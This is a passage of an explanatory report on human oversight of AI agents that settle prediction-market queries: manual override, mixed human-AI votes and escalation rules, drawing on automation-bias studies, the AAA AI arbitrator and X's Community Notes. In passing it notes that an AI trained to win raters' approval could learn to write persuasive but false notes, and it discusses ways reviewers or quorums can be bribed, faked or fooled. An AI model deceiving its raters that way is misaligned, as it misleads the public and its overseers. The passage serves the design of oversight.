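Experts also defer to wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Switches to a wrong answer stayed at about 7% of assessments under time pressure, but the pressure seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

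In other studies, people more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting right advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the analysed trials, and rejecting right advice was more common.

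Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively, while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The researchers think that military training may explain the cadets' better judgement. But the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. People who can identify the aircraft have less reason to take advice. If skill explains the difference, an operator would do better to hire reviewers who know the subject than to train reviewers to use AI.

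In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewers failed in both directions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. One group had no AI advice. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate.

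The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and its advice shifted their choices against women and Italians. They also ignored much of the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. These frequent overrides did not remove the bias, and most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. On average, those with AI advice earned no more than those without it. Participants later asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

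Research on courts has produced similar findings. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted how defendants would behave. Those who saw an algorithm's recommendation did better than those who did not, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. In the formula's terms, *pf* was larger than (1 − *p*)*d*. The review also covers a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. Additional information helped predict these judges' decisions but not the other judges', which suggests that the better judges were using something the algorithm lacked. A reviewer who checks sources that the agents never saw would have a similar advantage.

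More accurate AI may also make reviewers less watchful, a phenomenon known as "falling asleep at the wheel". Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an experiment in which more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was good. If the same happens with oracles, *d* falls as *p* rises, and review stops helping earlier than the table suggests.

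None of these experiments had people review answers to market questions. A reviewer predicting how a borrower or a defendant will behave cannot look up the answer, whereas someone who settles a query can usually consult the rules and a source, and has minutes or hours instead of seconds. This should raise *d* and lower *f* on clear questions. It helps less with questions like whether an interim deal counts as a "permanent" peace, where the reviewer has to interpret the rules. The emissions task resembles the clear questions, but its participants were online workers with little at stake.

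Operators will find it hard to measure *d* and *f* on live queries because, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, judging whether a decision was biased requires knowing the right outcome. An operator could mix in old queries whose answers are known, show the reviewer deliberately wrong answers to some of them, and count how many wrong answers the reviewer corrects and how many right ones the reviewer makes wrong. Reviewers who recognise the old queries would invalidate the test, so the operator would have to choose obscure ones.

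### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

A working version of manual override exists outside blockchains. The American Arbitration Association, a US organisation that administers private dispute resolution, launched an "AI Arbitrator" on 3 November 2025. According to Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, it handles only construction disputes argued entirely on documents, and both sides must opt in. *International Arbitration*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, adds that the cases must be low in value and have no live witnesses or complex factual or legal issues.

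Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties file their arguments and evidence, usually with ten business days for each submission, and comment on the AI's summaries of them. The AI then drafts an award, which may include damages, and gives brief reasons. A human arbitrator "can approve, edit, or rewrite any part of the draft award" and signs the final version. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Afterwards, the arbitrator can correct clerical, typographical and calculation errors but cannot reconsider the decision.

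This avoids the re-signing problem, because the AI's draft has no legal force and only the human signs. It also gives the reviewer more to work with than a finished answer. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the human arbitrator reviews and edits the AI's summaries of the key issues and comments on its analysis of them before the AI drafts the award. The arbitrator can therefore correct a misunderstanding before it affects the outcome.

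Two features are less reassuring. The AI selects its own reviewer, the human arbitrator, from the association's roster, although a party can object on grounds such as bias and have the arbitrator replaced. The parties also never see the draft award, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or signed it unchanged.

The American Arbitration Association describes the AI's role in different ways. On its website, it says the tool "does not make case decisions on its own", but under the rules both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision". The second description is closer to manual override. The association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* (2026) adds that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the final award.

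There is little evidence so far of how well this works. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported in May that the system had not issued any awards by March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. As of March, then, nobody could know how often arbitrators change a draft in a real case or whether the changes improve it.

The association nevertheless advertises "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35%. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes a different claim by the association, that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%.

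### Arguments for and against an override

The main argument for manual override is that a person sees every answer before it takes effect. On the questions where Kota's models all agreed, the reviewer from the table would have corrected 57 of the 114 errors that escalation misses and made about 26 of the 864 right answers wrong. The override is clearly worth having at that level of AI accuracy.

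The other advantage is that one identifiable person is in charge, which matters to people who use such systems. In *From Skeptic to Steward* (2026), Pipkin describes how he helped to test the AI arbitrator and came to trust it, partly because an experienced arbitrator reviews and signs the award. He is on the association's panel of construction arbitrators, so he may be easier to reassure than a losing party. Naming a reviewer also achieves little if that person takes the blame for an answer but lacks the time or authority to change it.

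The most obvious drawback of manual review is delay. The expert who checked answers for Bosse and colleagues needed 13 minutes per question. At that rate, 1,000 queries a day would keep 27 people busy for eight hours each. Delay matters less where the system already has a waiting period. Polymarket's markets wait two hours for a possible challenge, and a reviewer could work during that time. Human review is too slow for a contract that has to react to a market crash within seconds.

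A harder objection is that reviewers may approve answers without properly checking them. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award that relied on legal authorities an AI tool had apparently invented. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. The case did not involve the association's system, but the arbitrator, like an override reviewer, could have changed anything before he signed. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* reports that the court did not prohibit arbitrators from using AI, and that it rejected a separate challenge to the substance of the award. The court annulled the award because the invented authorities were central to the reasoning, and it concluded that the arbitrator had effectively abdicated part of his role.

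Reviewers can reduce rubber-stamping by recording their own answer before opening the agents' answer. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it. This makes each review take about as long as settling the query from scratch, and it doesn't fully prevent the problem, since the pathologists also gave their own estimate first and still abandoned correct answers 38 times.

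Explanations can increase over-reliance on the AI, but they help when checking its output is much easier than doing the task alone. Links to the exact sentence in the rules and the exact line in the source are therefore likely to be more useful to an oracle's reviewer than a page of argument. The reviewer also needs working controls. EDPS (2025), a guide by the EU's data protection supervisor, examines the common assumptions that human operators have the authority to decide and suitable mechanisms to override the system.

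With a manual override, anyone who wants to change the outcome of a large market can bribe, threaten or hack one reviewer instead of a whole committee. The reviewer may also hold shares in the market. Supra describes caps on deposits, random assignment to committees and financial penalties to protect its agents from manipulation, but no equivalent protections for reviewers. Limiting the reviewer to a veto would stop an attacker from choosing the winner, but not from freezing the payout.

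Another remedy is to require two reviewers to agree on any amendment. If they worked independently, each with *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.03, they would correct 25% of errors and spoil 0.09% of right answers. Review would then raise 99% accuracy to about 99.2% instead of lowering it to 96.5%, and would raise 90% to 92.4%. Real reviewers read the same rules and the same AI answer, so their mistakes would overlap, as the models' do, and the gain would be smaller. An attacker would have to corrupt both reviewers to change an answer, but no single person would be in charge any more.

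## Assisted validation by people voting alongside AI agents

A manual override that requires two reviewers to agree is already a small vote. In assisted validation, people vote in the same quorum as the AI agents, so nobody can change an answer alone. The people's votes matter only if the agents cannot reach the quorum without them. They improve accuracy only if people and models tend to get different questions wrong, and experiments in medicine and other fields suggest they often do.

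### How many seats people need

In a committee of nine where an answer needs six votes, seven AI agents can settle a query without the votes of the two human members. If the committee instead has five agents and four people, the agents are one vote short even when they all agree, so at least one person must agree with them.

Let *n* be the number of agents on the committee, *m* the number of people and *q* the number of votes an answer needs. An answer needs at least *q* − *n* human votes, or none if *n* ≥ *q*. People can block an answer on which all the agents agree only if *n* < *q*, and they can decide a query without the agents only if *m* ≥ *q*.

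| AI agents | People | Human votes needed if all agents agree | Can people block? | Can people decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0 | No | No |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | Yes, if all four refuse | No |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | Yes, if four refuse | Yes, if all six agree |

With a two-thirds quorum, people need more than a third of the seats to block an outcome on their own and at least two-thirds to decide one. In the earlier example, two trade lawyers voted alongside five agents under a quorum of five. They could block "signed" only because one agent had already dissented.

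In the middle row, if all five agents are wrong and all four people are right, the people can block the wrong answer, but the right one is still two votes short. The query stays open until the committee votes again or passes it on. People can correct a unanimous error by the agents within the vote only in the last row, where they hold two-thirds of the seats.

Supra does not specify how much a human vote counts. Equal votes are the simplest option, but designers could also give human votes more weight. If each human vote counts double in the committee of seven agents and two people, there are 11 votes. A two-thirds quorum then needs eight, so the seven agents can no longer settle a query alone.

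Reserved seats guarantee that people take part, but two reserved seats out of nine don't give them the power to block a decision. A rule that at least one person must sign does, whatever the number of seats, but one careless or corrupt person is enough to satisfy it.

This last rule is awkward to combine with a threshold signature, which hides how individual members voted, so the contract cannot check that one signer was human. The contract could instead require two signatures, one from the agents and one from the people.

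Designers must also decide what happens when people do not vote. If an answer always needs six votes out of nine seats, an absent person has the same effect as one who votes against it. If it needs two-thirds of the votes cast, the five agents can settle the query by themselves whenever the four people are absent.

### When a human vote is worth more than another model's

Adding a person to Kota's committee of three models could raise the number of independent votes more than adding a fourth model, according to the formula Kohli used. A fourth model with the same overlap in its errors would raise the number only from 1.36 to 1.43. A person would raise it to 1.7 if their errors had a correlation of 0.3 with the models' errors, and to 2.1 if their errors were unrelated to the models'.

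A person voting alongside AI agents can help even if they are no better than the models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant model.

However, the formula measures how much information the votes contain, not whether the counting rule uses it. If three models agree on a wrong answer and one person dissents, a simple majority still produces the wrong answer. Adding one human vote would not have corrected any of the 114 unanimous errors in Kota's data, so the person also needs the power to block a result.

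People can also make the same mistakes as the models. Suppose a committee of five agents and four people needs six votes to settle the market, and a news agency wrongly reports that ministers have signed the trade agreement. If everyone relies on that report, the committee votes nine to none for "signed", and including people has not prevented the error.

Suppose each person has an even chance of finding the ministry's own text, which shows only the negotiators' initials. All four have to find it to block the wrong answer, because five agents and one misled person make the six votes needed to pass it. The chance that all four find it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If an answer needed eight votes, two dissenting people could block it, and the chance of blocking the wrong answer would be 69%. But any two members could then hold up a correct answer too.

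People therefore need their own sources, and they need to vote before they see the agents' answers. A commit-reveal vote, which UMA's token holders already use, can enforce this order by keeping every vote sealed until after the deadline. This stops people from copying earlier votes, but they can still ask a chatbot privately. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes such private chatbot use as a new kind of social influence on forecasters, because many people can consult the same source.

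In an experiment on cancer diagnosis, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that participants with AI assistance during the task were more accurate, shared fewer errors with one another and gained more from a majority vote. The experiment compared errors only among people, but in a quorum that includes AI agents, it also matters whether people's remaining errors match the agents'. A person who copies an agent's answers will repeat all of its errors.

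### Tests of mixed human and AI votes

The largest test of mixed groups comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 sets of diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online training platform. They also gave the cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

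The researchers then combined the lists by computer. A diagnosis earned more points if it ranked higher on a list and if the list's source had been more accurate on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight for accuracy, and all the physicians shared one. The researchers formed the groups only in the calculation, so the physicians' answers stayed independent of the models'.

Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the five models combined beat 85% of physicians. Adding a single physician to any model still improved its accuracy. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30–38% of the time, depending on the model. Models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong.

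Prediction markets would probably gain less from this effect. The physicians and models chose from tens of thousands of possible disorders, so their wrong answers were spread across many diagnoses while their correct answers matched. That cannot happen when the only answers are yes and no. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the advantage holds particularly for open-ended questions. The models are also old by now, and Zöller and colleagues think the gains are an upper bound for real clinics because editors had selected the cases.

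For yes-or-no questions, the best evidence comes from a method called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. This amounts to a two-out-of-three quorum of one AI and two people, except that the second person votes only when needed.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated the tree with more than 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. It compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision, much as in a manual override. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

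The tree's advantage came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of these cases, whereas people who received the same correct advice accepted it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received wrong advice that contradicted them kept their own right answer 80% of the time. A reviewer with an override therefore corrects more of the AI's wrong answers than the vote does, but also overturns more of its right ones. The vote did better overall because the AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time.

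Even a vote that beats an override may do worse than the AI alone. The two-out-of-three vote departs from the AI's answer only when both people contradict it. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right and *h* the probability that each person is right, and assume that all three make their errors independently. On yes-or-no questions, the vote then corrects (1 − *p*)*h*² of the answers and spoils *p*(1 − *h*)², so it improves on the AI if

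*h* / (1 − *h*) > √(*p* / (1 − *p*))

| AI accuracy | Accuracy each person must exceed |
|---|---|
| 83% | 69% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 91% |

People can therefore be less accurate than the AI and still improve its answers, because a wrong change requires two people to make the same mistake. They need to be more accurate if their errors overlap, as they would after reading the same false report. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) finds by simulation that the tree cannot beat both the AI and a majority of three people when people's and the AI's decisions overlap heavily.

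In another experiment, extra votes helped human judges but not AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of claims about science and technology to human or AI judges. With weighted voting, the human judges' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No method of combining AI judges produced a significant gain, even with more judges.

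### Why many human-AI teams do worse than the better partner

A larger body of research seems to contradict these results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, using standard deviations to compare results across different tasks. Human-AI combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

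The result depended on whether the human or the AI was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the same analysis that combinations did better than the stronger partner by 0.46 when that was the human, and worse by 0.54 when it was the AI. The later evidence was less negative, with no overall effect in the studies from 2022–23, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025).

Newer models have not reversed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published an update covering 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all new to the analysis. Human-AI combinations scored 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples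 of 30 papers at each stage.

These averages apply more to manual override than to assisted validation because, as Berger and colleagues point out, research on human-AI teams has mostly studied people who receive AI advice before deciding. A person who casts a separate vote does not have to judge whether the advice is good. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that this association may not be causal. An oracle could have agents collect sources and people interpret the rules, but the people would then depend on the agents' search.

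Practice with feedback might also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 2024 data, found tentative evidence of better results when participants were told whether their answers were right. An oracle can give its voters this feedback only if something other than their vote establishes the right answer.

### Community Notes, where AI drafts and people vote

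In Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, contributors propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate them. Since September 2025, AI systems may also propose notes, but only people may rate notes, and those ratings decide whether a note appears.

The count is not a simple majority. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

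*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ the rater's general generosity and *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ the match between the viewpoints of rater and note. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, measures the note's appeal across viewpoints, and a note appears publicly only if *i*ₙ is high enough. If only one political side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for the good ratings and *i*ₙ stays low.

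An oracle could adapt the idea by requiring separate majorities of agents and people. In the committee of five agents and four people, an answer would need three votes from each group. Two well-informed people could then block the false report about the trade agreement, again with a 69% chance. A correct answer could still pass if two agents voted against it.

AI drafts have done well under human votes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a three-month trial of an AI writer on the live platform. It compares the AI writer's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones, using 108,169 ratings. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. A smaller share of the AI notes appeared publicly (13% against 18%), but they tended to arrive later and receive fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly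 better.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, reports that by June 2026 X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown. On 30% of the posts with a published note, only people had proposed notes.

The main constraint was human attention. A note effectively needs ten ratings to appear, and more than half of the undecided notes had fewer. X's AI writer therefore predicts which notes raters will approve, withholds weak drafts and deletes some notes after only three or four ratings. People still have the final vote, but this filtering increasingly determines which notes they vote on. The AI writer's notes took up just 22% of all ratings.

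Raters' approval also doesn't guarantee that a note is accurate. They judge whether it is helpful, and Li, De and colleagues warn that an AI trained to win their approval could learn to write persuasive but false notes. Raters read the AI's text before voting, so their judgments are less independent than those of the physicians. In an oracle, they would be more like reviewers with a veto than members of a mixed quorum. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a newer feature that mixes the roles further, "Collaborative Notes", which an AI drafts and then revises as people rate them and suggest changes.

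### Earlier oracles built on human input

Blockchain designers used human votes before language models could process news. *Intelligent Human-input-based Blockchain Oracle (IHiBO)* (Yu, Zichichi and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples, ASTRAEA and Augur. ASTRAEA settles true-or-false questions through a voting game. Augur requires holders of its reputation tokens to report outcomes at set times, and other users can dispute the reports.

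Their own system, IHiBO, collects arguments instead of votes. In their example, two fund managers argue for buying a stock because the company has donated to charity and adopted a promising technology. A third argues for selling because the company's leader is accused of fraud and sales are poor. The software records which arguments contradict each other and gives priority to those that more managers hold, so it recommends buying. The fraud accusation is overridden because only one manager raised it, even if it is the best argument.

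Yu and colleagues built a working prototype on a private blockchain. It records why people reached a decision, which a vote alone does not. But the software only processes the managers' arguments and does not vote.

No oracle discussed so far is known to have settled live queries with a mixed quorum of people and AI agents. The case for assisted validation therefore rests on results from other fields, mostly from groups that researchers assembled on a computer after the fact.

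### Slow, copied and fake votes

Staffing is the most obvious problem. Having four people vote on every query requires four times the staff of a single override reviewer, or 108 people for 1,000 queries a day. The hybrid confirmation tree needs fewer, because the second person votes only after a disagreement. Disagreements occurred in 22–49% of cases in Berger and colleagues' datasets, so it would need 33 to 40 people. Either way, the answer takes minutes at best. Supra's plan to reduce or withhold slow agents' rewards would put human voters at a disadvantage if it applied to them.

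Penalties can also discourage people from voting independently. Supra's agents can lose their deposits for inaccurate answers, and they build their reputations partly by agreeing with the final consensus. Suppose the same rules apply to people, and all five agents in the committee of nine answer "signed". A person who has found the ministry's text knows that voting "delayed" will fail unless the other three people do the same, so copying the agents is safer. The temptation to copy is greatest when the agents are unanimously wrong, which is when an independent human vote would be most valuable.

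Sealed votes reduce this temptation only a little, since people can often guess the agents' answer or run a similar model themselves. Judging voters against an answer that the committee did not produce would be better. Supra's proposed challenge process, in which a new committee reviews the answer, could help if it also rewarded people who had voted against an error. But a new committee of similar agents may repeat the error and fine the people who were right.

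Fake identities can remove the protection that human seats provide. One trader may register many accounts, or a bot may hold a human seat. Deposits make this more expensive, but they don't prove that each voter is a separate person. If a trader controls 10% of the accounts from which the system draws four human voters at random, the trader has about a 34% chance of getting at least one seat. One seat is enough to complete the quorum when all five agents are wrong in the trader's favour.

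An identity check would not catch a real person who pastes in a chatbot's answer. An operator could test for this by including old queries that all the agents got wrong. A voter who keeps repeating the agents' mistakes is probably copying or reading the same sources. Either way, that voter adds little to the vote.

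## Escalation to people when AI agents disagree

Assisted validation takes people's time on every query, including the easy ones. Escalation sends people only the queries that meet a set trigger, so its accuracy depends on how well the trigger identifies the AI agents' wrong answers. In Kota's data, disagreement among the agents identifies 44% of the wrong answers. Adding low confidence as a second trigger raises this to 94%, but people must then review more than half of all queries.

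### What can trigger an escalation

The simplest trigger for escalation is a split vote. The designers choose how large the majority must be, and any query that falls short goes to a reviewer. If the agents also discuss the query, it is safer to have them vote before the discussion and to escalate based on that first vote. In Kota's debate experiment, a system that checked for disagreement only after the debate would have settled 58 questions on which the models had at first disagreed, and got little more than half of them right. Supra's agents, by contrast, vote only on a summary of their discussion.

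Low stated confidence can trigger a review even when the oracle uses a single model. *ResolveX*, by Ramadoss and Salivati, describes a prototype on a test network that uses Google's Gemini to settle a market and give a confidence score. If the score is 90% or above, the market pays out within a minute; otherwise, the query goes to registered jurors. The developers assume AI can settle 80% of markets this way.

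A model that reports 90% confidence may be right less than 90% of the time. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo judge which of two chatbot answers was better. It agreed with the majority of human judges 72% of the time, but its stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average and was usually too high. Its confidence scores were also barely better than chance at separating the judgements that matched the human majority from those that did not. Confidence was much more useful in Kota's experiment, at least for unanimous answers, perhaps partly because the questions had factual answers. An operator has to test confidence scores on its own kind of query before relying on them.

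Letting models abstain can expose errors that a forced yes or no hides. One of Kota's questions was whether the S&P 500 share index would exceed 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts published in 2023 and 2024. The three models, which had to answer yes or no, answered "no" because no source reported that the index had crossed that level. If they had been given a third option, such as "the sources do not cover this period", at least one of them might have chosen it and sent the query to a person. A cruder check that does not rely on the models is to escalate any query for which every source is older than the period in question.

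Some split votes fail to reach a quorum, but a four-to-one vote still meets a two-thirds quorum. A committee can also miss its quorum because some agents crash or run out of time, so people may receive a query that is easy to answer.

A query can be escalated to a person because of the value at stake or because an outsider challenges the answer. Neither requires the agents to disagree, so either can bring a unanimous error to a reviewer. Supra lets applications demand a larger quorum for high-value decisions, but this only adds AI votes. A value trigger would send every query above a set amount, say $1 million, to a reviewer. The operator should measure the amount when the market settles, since most of the trading may happen after it opens. Challenges work only if someone checks the answers, which Supra would encourage by giving successful challengers part of the deposits that the mistaken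 agents lose. To get human review, designers would have to replace Supra's second committee of agents with people.

### Supra's steps after a deadlock

In Supra's design, a deadlocked committee votes again on a different agent's summary. If it is still deadlocked, the query may go to a larger committee or to people. Human review is optional, and an application without it relies on AI agents throughout. Supra limits how long the agents may deliberate but does not give a number of rounds.

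The number of rounds matters because each one gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Suppose a misleading summary has a 20% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted in each round, and the committee otherwise stays deadlocked. The chance that the wrong answer passes within three rounds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The contract then receives a valid signature, just as if the committee had agreed in the first round. Supra plans to attach data about the quorum to each answer. If that data included the number of failed rounds, the system could escalate any answer that needed more than one round.

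A larger committee of similar models is unlikely to help much. Going from three models like Kota's to nine would triple the cost and add only about 0.2 independent votes, by the formula Kohli used. The larger committee would help more if it searched for new sources.

### When it pays to ask a person

The classic rule for when a machine should decline to answer comes from C.-K. Chow's papers on character recognition, published in 1957 and 1970. The rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and *c* to a declined one. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the machine should answer only if *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of *c* = 0.2. On a yes-or-no question, the machine then answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is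 below 0.2, and otherwise declines.

An oracle's reviewers cost money and make mistakes of their own. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong payout, *R* the cost of a review and *e* the probability that the reviewer is wrong. Trusting the AI has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and asking the reviewer costs *R* + *eL*. The system should therefore escalate if

1 − *p* > *R*/*L* + *e*

With a perfect reviewer, this is Chow's rule with *c* = *R*/*L*. The cost of declining can vary by case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), and this variation justifies stricter thresholds on larger markets. Suppose a review costs $50 and the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time. With $1,000 at stake, the system should escalate if the AI's chance of being right is below 93%. With $1 million at stake, the threshold is just under 98%, and it hardly rises after that because the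 reviewer's errors make up nearly all of the cost of escalating. Escalation does not improve accuracy on a query that the AI is more likely than the reviewer to get right, however large the market.

Chow assumed that the probabilities are known exactly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they usually are not, and that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. An agent's stated confidence is one such estimate.

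In selective prediction, the system ranks its answers from most to least reliable and settles only those above a cut-off, so it does not need exact probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, judge such a system by its coverage and the error rate among the answers it gives. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains that an operator can fix the error rate and seek the highest coverage, or fix the coverage and seek the lowest error rate.

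Kota ranked the 1,189 questions by the models' average confidence, but placed all questions with unanimous answers above those with split answers. The answers were 97.5% correct in the top half of the ranking and 90.1% correct in the top three quarters. An operator with enough reviewers for only a quarter of these questions would have to accept an error rate of about 10% on the rest. Getting that rate below 3% would require enough reviewers for about half.

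Unlike selective prediction, learning to defer takes into account how good the reviewers are. The system sends a query to a person if that person is more likely than the AI to be right, which is the rule above with *R* = 0. The AI may therefore keep a query on which it has low confidence because the reviewer would do even worse. The system may also send the reviewer a query that the AI would probably get right, if the reviewer knows more. In an example from *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022), the AI has only a chest X-ray, while the doctor also has the patient's records. An oracle's reviewer might have a similar advantage if they can read the language in which a ministry publishes its decisions.

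Ideally, designers train the AI and the deferral rule together. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of an expert who handles the larger of two groups of cases well. A model trained alone is optimised for average performance across both groups, but would be more useful if it specialised in the smaller one. The operator of an oracle built on general-purpose models cannot easily retrain them, but could choose agents and sources that are strong where the reviewers are weak.

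Most of these methods also assume that a reviewer's accuracy never changes. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system tracks a reviewer's recent results and defers to the reviewer less when those results get worse. It beat standard methods on three tasks, although the reviewers were simulated. Oracle reviewers may also tire, so a trigger that sends them more queries could make each review less accurate. Oracle operators would find it hard to copy the method because they seldom learn quickly whether a reviewer was right.

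### What "Trust or Escalate" guarantees

Jung and colleagues choose the cut-off to guarantee a set rate of agreement with people. Their method, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, needs a sample of cases that people have already judged (500 in the main tests). It starts with a strict cut-off, such as a confidence of 0.999, and counts how often the AI and the people disagree on the cases above it. From this count it calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, since the sample may understate that rate by chance. It then lowers the cut-off step by step as long as the upper limit stays within the operator's target.

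In Kota's results, the models made 12 errors on the 563 unanimous answers with higher confidence, or 2.1%. Allowing for luck in the sample raises this to an upper limit of about 3.1%, at 90% certainty. An operator with a sample like this could therefore promise 96.9% agreement, not 97.9%. Even that figure assumes the questions are independent, and many of Kota's were not.

Jung and colleagues also replace the model's stated confidence with a score based on simulated judgements. They show the model examples of one person's past judgements, have it judge the new case as that person might, and repeat this for up to five people. The score is the level of agreement among the simulated judgements, and using it roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error. If a cheap model's score is too low, the case goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest model's score is also too low, the system gives no answer.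 An oracle would then send the case to people.

In a test on comparing summaries with a 90% agreement target, the system covered 56% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 alone, trusted whenever its confidence reached 90%, covered 90% of cases but met the target in only 42% of runs.

The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same population as the sample. Jung and colleagues tested a mild difference between the two by taking the sample and the test cases from different chatbots' answers, and the system still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. An oracle faces larger changes, such as an election year or a trader who writes a market to fool the agents. The system is also only guaranteed to agree with people, so if the people who judged the sample made a systematic mistake, it will be calibrated to repeat it. Finally, the guarantee applies to the average of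 all settled cases, so an oracle could meet a 97% target overall while doing badly on questions about companies, on which Kota's weighted vote scored 58%.

The cases on which the AI gave no answer were also harder for people. On average, 82% of the human judges sided with the majority on these cases, compared with 90% on the cases the AI settled. Operators therefore should not assume that reviewers will be as accurate on escalated queries as on ordinary ones.

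### How accurate escalation can be

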